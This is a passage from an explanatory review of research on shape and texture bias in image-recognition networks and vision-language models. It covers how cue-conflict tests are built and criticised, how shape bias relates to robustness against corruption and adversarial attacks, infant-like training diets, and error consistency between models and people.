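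People can't switch cues at will either. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

Newer VLMs follow instructions about some cues almost perfectly and about others hardly at all. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families on seven conflicts between cues, none of which was shape against texture. Some images showed one object in the left half and another in the right. With a suitable prompt, the four models they studied most closely named the object in the requested half at least 99% of the time.

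The conflict closest to shape versus texture used hybrid images, which combine the coarse form of one object with the fine detail of another. Among answers that matched either object, people named the one whose coarse form was shown 80% of the time, and the four VLMs did so 42% to 60% of the time. When prompts asked for the coarse form, the VLMs' range rose only to 57% to 68%.

To find the cause, the researchers trained probes to identify both objects from a model's internal activity. The probes were right 96% to 99% of the time when the objects lay side by side, but at most 72% of the time for the hybrid images. A prompt can only help the language part of the model select from what the image part passes on, and here much of the information was missing or hard to extract. In two models, the researchers added a small set of learned numbers to the image network's input, and choices of the requested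 cue rose to between 87% and 99%. These image networks could therefore separate the two objects, although a prompt did not make them do so.

### Are both cues equally visible?

A preference for shape over texture means little if an observer can't recognise the texture. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another less about the textures than the shapes. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

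The human shape bias of 96% may therefore be partly due to textures that people could not identify. Someone who recognises a cat's outline but not the animal skin that fills it can only answer "cat". This could also explain why people who tried to ignore the shape still named it so often.

Style transfer favours networks because it uses a neural network's internal features to define texture. The images therefore preserve what a network measures, which may not be what a person recognises. Style transfer also gives no direct control over the strength of each cue. In one image, an elephant texture makes the keyboard beneath it unrecognisable.

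Style transfer, which is used to make cue-conflict images, does not separate shape from texture cleanly. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognised each category in cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it in pure shapes (silhouettes and edge drawings). Accuracy on the shape labels correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the shape cue consists mostly of local contours. Accuracy on the texture labels was also related to accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. This is hard to avoid when the "bottle texture" consists of rows of bottles.

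Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out two further sources of bias. The texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it, which favors texture because a CNN adds up evidence from all over the image. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

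In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on a version of the images that kept texture only on the object. Shape bias rose substantially across the networks, and for ordinary networks it rose about as much as it did with training on repainted photographs. The networks had not changed, so the original score must depend partly on how much texture surrounds the object. Part of the rise could also come from the object's outline, which is easier to see against an empty background.

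### What the ratio hides

Shape bias can be high even if a network is bad at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same score. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, without getting better at shapes.

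Another problem is that the short list of answers can give a network credit for a shape it did not rank first. Suppose a network's best guess for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second guess is "cat". Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so the test records "cat". According to Kim and colleagues, CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average with the full list of labels, and in 20% with the short one. They named the texture in 21% with the full list and 30% with the short one.

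The ratio may change much less than these accuracies. In the same study, ResNet-50's shape bias was 19% with the full list and 22% with the short one. The short list therefore seriously weakens claims about how well a network recognises shapes, but it does not explain why ResNet-50 chose textures so much more often than people did.

### Testing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image shows only one cue. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten of the categories, such as hourglass and iPod, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and honeycomb, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them, which removed the outline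 but kept the surface pattern.

People found these images much easier. They recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.98 and 0.80.

A network scores 1 point on an image if it ranks the correct label first among all the labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Its *shape sensitivity* is its average score on the shape images, and its *texture sensitivity* is its average score on the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The table compares shape preference with the shape bias that the same researchers measured on cue-conflict images with the short list of labels.

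| Network | Shape bias (cue conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |
| CMT-B | 30% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Inception V3 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 57% |

ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shapes and textures, although it classified images by texture nearly four times out of five when the two conflicted. The ratio was most clearly misleading for the version trained to resist attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. Its shape bias was more than three times the ordinary version's, but it was worse at recognising shapes. CMT-B, which combines a CNN with a transformer, was the best of the six models at recognising shapes despite a shape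 bias of only 30%.

Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained differently, the more accurate ones on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Among CNNs of different designs, shape sensitivity was higher in those whose units could draw on a larger area of the image, and texture sensitivity was higher in those restricted to a small area. REFINED-BIAS also found a preference for shape in all the tested versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DINOv2 (a transformer trained on images without labels). Cue-conflict images had given no clear result for two of the three OpenCLIP models.

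However, unlike the original test, REFINED-BIAS has no images in which shape and texture conflict, so it can't show which cue an observer follows when the two disagree. If accuracy stands in for sensitivity, people's shape preference is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.87), or 53%, which is close to ResNet-50's. Yet people chose the shape 96% of the time when it conflicted with a texture. Two observers can therefore be equally good at recognising both cues and still resolve a conflict in opposite ways.

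The case for REFINED-BIAS is also partly circular. Kim and colleagues judged it by whether certain training methods raised shape preference as they expected. Four kinds of training did, but none had a significant effect with categories whose shapes or textures were less distinctive. White contours on black also look nothing like a photograph, and CNNs do badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture, which is partly why Geirhos and colleagues had turned to cue-conflict images. A low shape sensitivity may therefore still reflect unfamiliarity with drawings.

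### Taking one cue away

Another approach is to remove one cue from an ordinary photograph and see how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues did this with 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the object's overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt its local shapes. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

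Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of written names instead of icons and could say the image was unclear. The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
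| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture, because ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing. But the two changes were not equally strong. In their measurements, the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter almost identical to the one used in this test left about 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have lowered accuracy further.

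Comparing observers on the same image change is safer. When the texture was smoothed, ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%, so with basic training the network depended on texture much more than people did. The newer training, with more varied and heavily altered images, narrowed the gap with the same architecture, and CLIP came close to people on all four image changes.

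Cutting a photograph into nine pieces and shuffling them barely affected people's ability to recognise the object, so they did not need its overall shape either. People usually answer with the shape when it conflicts with the texture, but in an ordinary photograph they can recognise an object from the cues that remain when its shape is disrupted.

Part of the dispute over CNNs is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and note that it can contain small shapes, as a wall of bottles does. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A CNN that recognises a cat by small patterns of eyes, whiskers and fur could count as texture-based under the first definition and shape-based under the second.

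The answer also depends on the training data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on aerial photographs and found that smoothing the texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no standard outline. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour reduced accuracy the most.

### Rearranging the parts

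None of these tests isolates the ability to recognise a whole from the arrangement of its parts. Doshi and colleagues tested this ability with *visual anagrams*, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. They made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, using an image generator that adjusted the pieces until both arrangements looked right.

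A network that goes only by the pieces cannot tell the two pictures apart. The *configural shape score* is therefore the share of pairs in which a network recognises both pictures. Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/81, or about 1%. A network that recognised each picture half the time, independently of the other, would score 25%.

ResNet-50 scored 17%. BagNets, which can't relate distant parts of an image, scored between 1% and 6%, so the joins between neighbouring pieces must provide little information. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, scored 78%. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was almost the same, at 76% and 75%. One version of DINOv2 scored 61% after training on images alone, so training on text is not necessary for a high score. The best models approached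 the human score.

Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 does this by limiting which patches of the image could exchange information in its middle layers. The score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with its nearest neighbours, but changed little when only those neighbours were blocked. The model therefore seems to identify the animal by relating parts that are far apart.

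The anagrams look like paintings, which could put networks trained only on ImageNet photographs at a disadvantage. SigLIP was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images, so some of its lead may come from exposure to paintings. This exposure is unlikely to explain the whole lead, given how much DINOv2's score depended on distant connections.

Across the 86 networks, the configural shape score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The correlation was weaker for networks trained to raise shape bias. Training on repainted photographs and training to resist attacks both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on performance on the anagrams.

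Lu and colleagues found the same discrepancy with another test, in which the elements of a scene are arranged to form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named the hidden shape in only 14% of images, while their own network, trained in an infant-like way, named it in 36%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are both now old, named it in 15% and 21%, even when prompted to look for it.

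### What survives of the original claim?

On cue-conflict images, CNNs trained on ImageNet do choose the texture far more often than people. The faults in the images may exaggerate the gap, but ResNet-50 also depended more on texture in the smoothing experiment, which involved no cue conflict or style transfer.

ResNet-50 recognises contours about as well as textures, and its accuracy drops badly when local shapes are scrambled, so the stronger claim that CNNs recognise objects by texture and not by shape is wrong. Its main weakness is in using the arrangement of an object's parts when the parts alone don't identify it. The claim also doesn't describe neural networks in general, because models such as SigLIP and DINOv2 can use that arrangement, and the VLMs from 2023 and 2024 mostly went by shape rather than texture.

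Shape bias is still useful for describing which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict. To compare models, researchers need to use the same images and procedure for all of them. AlexNet, for example, scored 43% in the original study but 26% in the one by Kim and colleagues. The score is easier to interpret alongside the share of images in which a model named the shape, the texture or neither. Alone, it is a poor measure of how well a model recognises shapes.

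The score is also a poor measure of human likeness. A model could approach the human figure of 96% by losing the ability to recognise textures, and that figure itself depends on textures that people often failed to identify. The score also does not locate a category boundary, because each image mixes shape and texture at a single, unmeasured strength. To find a boundary, researchers would have to strengthen the elephant skin in steps and record where people and models stop answering "cat".

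## Does relying on shape make a model more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape bias would make networks more robust as well as more human-like. They reasoned that noise, rain and snow easily distort an object's texture but leave its shape fairly stable. They suggested that this could also explain why people recognise objects so well in poor conditions.

### The case for shape

Their evidence came from *Stylized ImageNet*, the repainted photographs used to raise ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Repainting them in styles taken from a collection of about 79,000 paintings left little useful texture. BagNet-9, the network limited to small patches, included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. For repainted ones, the figure was only 10%, even after the network was trained on them.

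The researchers then distorted ordinary photographs with noise, lower contrast and several filters. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs beat the standard one on every distortion except blur, although its training had included none of these distortions.

Results on ImageNet-C, a larger test, fit the argument less well. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths. A network's score is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. The standard network scored 76.7 and the one trained only on repainted photographs scored 77.3. Training on repainted and ordinary photographs together lowered the score to 69.3. The network trained only on repainted photographs was 16 percentage points less accurate than the standard network on undamaged photographs, so corruption reduced its accuracy by less than these scores suggest.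 But a test of locating objects in photographs, where higher scores are better, gave a similar pattern. Training on repainted photographs alone left the score unchanged at about 71, while the mixture raised it to 74.

Even if shape bias and robustness had always risen together, this would not show that one caused the other. Repainting the training images removes texture as a clue, but it also makes the images much more varied, and varied training data can improve robustness by itself. Researchers still infer that relying on shape makes models more robust. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that early training on shapes raised both shape bias and accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, and attributes the gain in accuracy to the use of shape.

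### Shape without the paint

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used edge maps to separate the two effects. An edge map shows an object's contours in black and white, so it removes texture without adding variety of style. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using edge maps, repainted photographs or combinations of the two, and then continued the training with ordinary photographs mixed in. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs.

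The table shows each network's answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and its average accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 65% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 78% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62% |
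| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 72% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 72% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79% |

Edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Repainting the edge maps raised that accuracy by about 10 points. Blending the photographs back in raised it by another 7, although the number of shape answers fell by more than half.

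Mummadi and colleagues judged shape bias partly by the number of shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on repainted photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order. Their conclusion holds on either measure, because training on edge maps raised both without improving robustness, and the most robust network scored highest on neither.

Mummadi and colleagues found similar results with three other network designs. In a test with 200 categories, adding edge maps to repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52% to 48%. Styles taken from other photographs in the training set worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. They conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that shape bias was a by-product.

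This is strong evidence that increasing shape bias does not always make a model more robust to corruption, but it is weaker evidence about shape in general. Edge maps teach a network to use thin contours, which noise can break up. A network that used the relations between an object's parts might be more robust.

Another of their experiments suggests that standard networks already detect robust features but give them little weight. The researchers froze a trained network's filters and adjusted only the constants that rescale and shift the signals between layers. Adjusting these on blurred photographs raised accuracy on such photographs from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters hadn't changed, so the useful features must have been there already. But the researchers adjusted a separate copy of the network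 for each purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving more weight to shape would also have helped with blur.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Shape bias also rises in networks that never see a repainted photograph. In *adversarial training*, a program changes each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns to label the changed image correctly. Training looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average of

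max over Δ of L(θ, x + Δ, y)

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, Δ is a change within a fixed size limit, and L is the training penalty. The aim is *adversarial robustness*, meaning the model still gives the correct label under such attacks.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Adversarial training raised the average shape bias from 25% to 67% and ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from less than 1% to 36%.

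Adversarial training mostly did not make the networks more resistant to ordinary corruption. The researchers corrupted photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network had classified correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the corrupted photographs from 35% to 45% for AlexNet, but lowered it from 58% to 39% for GoogLeNet and from 57% to 49% for ResNet-50. The adversarially trained networks did much better than the standard ones on most images with little or no texture, such as silhouettes, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 4% to 22%.

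Chen and colleagues also found a possible common cause of shape bias and resistance to attacks. The filters in the first layer became smoother, so they let less pixel-level noise through. Attacks consist of fine patterns of pixels, and much of texture is fine detail too. A network that learns to ignore fine detail could therefore become both harder to attack and less reliant on texture without getting better at recognising shapes. The evidence is clearest for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Averaged over all layers, ResNet-50's filters became slightly rougher.

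The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues tested fits this account, since it recognised contour drawings less well than the ordinary version despite its high shape bias. Chen and colleagues' silhouette result is evidence against it, but the two tests used different kinds of picture, and Chen and colleagues excluded objects that either version had failed to recognise in the original photograph.

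### Forty-eight versions of one network

Comparing many networks can show whether shape bias predicts robustness across different kinds of training. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design and were trained only on ImageNet, but with different methods. Some learned from altered or repainted images, some from adversarial attacks, some partly without labels, and some with newer general-purpose recipes.

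The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, under attack, and under two kinds of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. One kind consisted of corrupted or unusually difficult photographs. The other, which they call "concepts", consisted of sketches, cartoons and repainted photographs.

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but this doesn't show that using shape harms recognition. Every network with a shape bias above 60% was trained on attacks or repainted photographs, and such training can lower accuracy for other reasons. The table shows seven of the networks.

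| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76% | 41% | 18% |
| Newer general-purpose recipe | 17% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| PixMix, a way of altering training images | 26% | 78% | 53% | 23% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, two more ways | 52% | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| Small attacks | 45% | 72% | 39% | 66% |
| Large attacks | 72% | 55% | 29% | 53% |
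| Repainted photographs only | 81% | 60% | 40% | 12% |

The network with the best accuracy on corrupted photographs had a fairly high shape bias. But the newer recipe beat the standard network by 9 points with a slightly lower shape bias, and PixMix beat it by 12 with little change in shape bias. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated clearly only with accuracy on the "concepts" images, and that correlation was moderate. It arises partly because those images include repainted photographs like the ones some of the networks had trained on. This overlap doesn't fully explain the correlation, because the network trained only on repainted photographs also recognised 30% of sketches, compared with 24% for the standard network, despite being much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

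Three of the 48 networks allow a closer comparison because they were produced with the same method of altering images, set to favour shape, texture or neither. They scored 48%, 42% and 48% respectively on corrupted photographs, so favouring shape seems to have been better than favouring texture, but no better than favouring neither. This is a weak test because the networks' shape biases differed by only 8 points.

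The networks most accurate under attack relied about equally on shape and texture, with a shape bias of about 50%. All of them had trained on attacks, so shape bias alone doesn't explain their accuracy. The network trained only on repainted photographs had the highest shape bias in the table but was less accurate under attack than the standard network.

The peak near 50% may also be weak evidence that a balance is best. Training on larger attacks raised shape bias further but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, which limits accuracy under attack. The network trained on small attacks kept 92% of its ordinary accuracy when attacked (66.4 out of 72.0), and the one trained on large attacks kept 96% (52.6 out of 54.5). By that measure, resistance kept rising past the supposed best balance. The test attacks were also smaller than those either network had trained on, so extra protection had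 little chance to help.

### Imitating an infant's eyesight

Lu and colleagues found larger gains in both shape bias and robustness when they trained models on a "developmental visual diet", a sequence of images that imitates how human vision develops from birth to age 25. The sequence uses measurements from earlier experiments on people to reproduce changes in acuity (sharpness of vision), colour vision, and contrast sensitivity (the ability to see faint patterns).

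To imitate contrast sensitivity, a program treats each image as a sum of light and dark waves, from broad to fine, and deletes the waves weaker than a threshold:

T = β × P × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest wave in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much of the image is missing at birth, and λ affects how quickly the missing part returns. With β = 0.0001, a network with no contrast sensitivity would lose every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. At full sensitivity the threshold is zero, so no waves are lost.

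Lu and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, on ecoset (1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories) and on a smaller version of ecoset with 280,000 images. They made three versions of the diet, which balanced accuracy and shape bias differently. In the version with the highest shape bias, each pass through the training images represented one month of life. In the version that favoured accuracy, each pass represented four months, so the period of poor vision was shorter.

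On ecoset, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. The version that favoured accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. A large rise in shape bias therefore need not lower ordinary accuracy, despite the correlation in Gavrikov and Keuper's networks. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the version that favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90%. The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs.

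The researchers then tested the balanced version on 16 kinds of degraded image. When the degradation was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on those with faults such as pixelation. As objects and faces became more blurred, its accuracy roughly followed that of 20 people in an earlier study.

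It also resisted attacks better. Under the strongest version of projected gradient descent, a standard attack, its accuracy was 39%, against 11% for the standard network. But these attacks were tiny. The largest changed each pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, half the limit Gavrikov and Keuper used.

Lu and colleagues argue that their method generalises better than adversarial training, which worked well against attacks of this kind but less well against what they call black-box attacks. Those attacks were random noise, not changes aimed at the network, so they are closer to corruption. The result is still useful, because under severe noise that corrupts scattered pixels, their method was about twice as accurate as adversarial training and took less than a quarter of the computing time.

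### Which part of the diet did the work?

Of the three changes, contrast sensitivity raised shape bias the most. A network trained with only that change reached a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for acuity alone and 85% for all three together. Contrast sensitivity also contributed most to robustness. Acuity and colour helped against some kinds of blur and JPEG compression but did little against noise or bad weather. Each condition was tested with only one trained network, so small differences between conditions mean little, but the gap between 73% and 41% is large. Earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on blur.

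Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the same levels of blur, colour and contrast over time than when they kept the natural order. They didn't report this comparison for robustness, so it's unclear whether poor vision has to come first for a network to become robust. *Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes* supports the general approach. Its networks started with infant-like images before switching to standard training, and they recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given only standard training.

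The contrast result doesn't establish that shape use caused the robustness. According to Lu and colleagues, strong broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones look more like texture. Deleting the weak ones from the training images therefore pushes a network towards shape. It may also teach the network to do without faint detail, which noise and small attacks disrupt most easily. The same change could then produce both shape use and robustness without either causing the other.

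### Why do shape bias and robustness rise together?

A common cause explains most of these results better than a direct effect of shape bias on robustness. Repainting, adversarial training and the visual diet all make fine detail less reliable during training, and all raise shape bias. They disrupt different kinds of detail, which could explain why adversarial training helps most against attacks and varied styles help against corruption. Edge maps are the main counterexample to a direct effect, since they raised shape bias without improving robustness to corruption.

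Relying on shape helps when texture is missing or misleading, as in silhouettes and sketches, but in ordinary photographs texture can be just as informative. In *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) used a version of ImageNet with balanced categories and also found that shape is not always the better cue.

Using shape in some other way may still directly make a model more robust. The visual-diet networks were better than others at finding hidden shapes formed by the elements of a scene, an ability that networks may not learn from edge maps. To test whether this ability improves robustness, researchers would need to strengthen it without also making the network less sensitive to fine detail.

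## Do models make mistakes on the same images as people?

Robustness tests count how many altered images a model gets right, but two observers with the same count can fail on different images. Suppose 100 images change evenly from duck to rabbit, and the correct label changes halfway, at 0.50. A person who switches from "duck" to "rabbit" at 0.40 mislabels ten ducks, and a model that switches at 0.60 mislabels ten rabbits. Both are 90% correct, but their boundaries are 0.20 apart and they have no errors in common.

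*Error consistency* measures how consistently two observers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with neural networks.

### From accuracy to error consistency

The calculation starts with the observed agreement, which is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. This share is high for any two accurate observers. If each is 95% correct, they agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one. The next step is therefore to calculate how much agreement their accuracies alone would produce.

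Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the observers' errors are unrelated, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

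Kappa is 1 if the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

For example, if two observers are each 80% correct, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76% of the images, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. With 100 images, the counts are:

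| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 68 | 12 |
| First observer wrong | 12 | 8 |

These observers share eight errors, compared with the four expected by chance. The two observers of the duck–rabbit series agree on 80% of the images, less than the 82% expected by chance, so their kappa is −0.11.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa using a hypothetical observer who copies some of another's results, right or wrong, and produces the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to copying one result in four.

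Kappa is harder to interpret when the two observers' accuracies differ. In the 2020 study, people averaged 75% correct on silhouettes and the networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies can agree on at most 79% of the images, which limits kappa to 0.56. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero however well the other does. A low kappa can therefore result from a difference in how many errors a model and people make, as well as in which images they get wrong.

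### The comparisons of 2020 and 2021

For the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared people's answers from the earlier shape-bias experiments with those of 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs and of CORnet-S, the network modelled on the brain's visual system. The experiments covered 160 edge drawings, 160 silhouettes and the cue-conflict images.

On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. The average between a person and a network was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet, the oldest of the three. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so CORnet-S's brain-inspired design made little difference to which images it got wrong. On all three kinds of images, the CNNs agreed with one another more than people did.

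The cue-conflict results partly repeat the shape-bias finding. If the shape counts as the correct answer, a network that names the texture is wrong on many images that people get right, so its kappa with people has to be low. But kappa between people and CNNs was also close to zero on the edge drawings, which have no conflicting texture. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors only on silhouettes.

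*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), a later and larger study, produced the *model-vs-human* benchmark, which has 17 sets of images and 85,120 answers from 90 people. Twelve of the sets alter photographs, for example with noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. The other five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and repainted photographs. Between four and ten people worked on each set. Everyone working on a set saw the same images, so researchers could compare errors image by image.

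The researchers tested 52 networks. The table shows seven of them, with accuracy and error consistency averaged over the 17 sets.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, another ordinary version | 1 million | 55% | 0.178 |
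| ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | 1 million | 50% | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was far more accurate than people, but its errors resembled human errors less than ResNet-50's did. CLIP had the most human-like errors. The two ordinary versions of ResNet-50 differed by 0.030, about half of the apparent gain from training on attacks, so small differences in this table may not mean much.

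The average also combines two patterns. On 12 of the sets, the models tended to be more accurate than people, and the more accurate models did not make errors that were more human-like. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were more accurate, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. That relationship may be partly arithmetic, because the highest possible kappa rises as a model's accuracy approaches the human level.

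Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks agree with one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. On edge drawings, kappa was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on repainted photographs. The training images mattered much less for silhouettes, where the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.67.

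### How certain are the scores?

Researchers had usually reported error consistency without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated these intervals by *bootstrapping*. For two observers, the method starts with a list of trials showing whether each observer was right. A program randomly draws as many trials as the list contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values is the confidence interval.

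To score a model on the 2021 benchmark, researchers average its kappa over the people who saw each strength of an alteration, then over the strengths, and finally over the 17 sets. Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation 10,000 times with resampled trials.

The main conclusion held: people still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. The ranking of the models was less certain. CLIP still came first, but each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. This overlap doesn't prove that any two models are tied. All the models were tested on the same images, so a confidence interval for the difference between two models could be narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

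Klein and colleagues also compared each redrawn ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The paper gives this share as 88%, but that is tau itself. With 52 models there are 1,326 pairs, so roughly 80 switched order in a typical redraw. The broad order is fairly stable, but the exact position of most models is not.

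The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. It uses the 2021 data for part of its behavioural score. On that part, CLIP again ranked first, and any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. This estimate is rougher because Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

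Bootstrapping does not remove the effect of unequal accuracy. People's accuracies were closer to one another's than to the models', and this alone makes a higher kappa between people more likely. The gap between people and models reflects a real difference in behaviour, but it's unclear how much of it comes from mistakes on different images and how much from different error rates.

### How many trials are enough?

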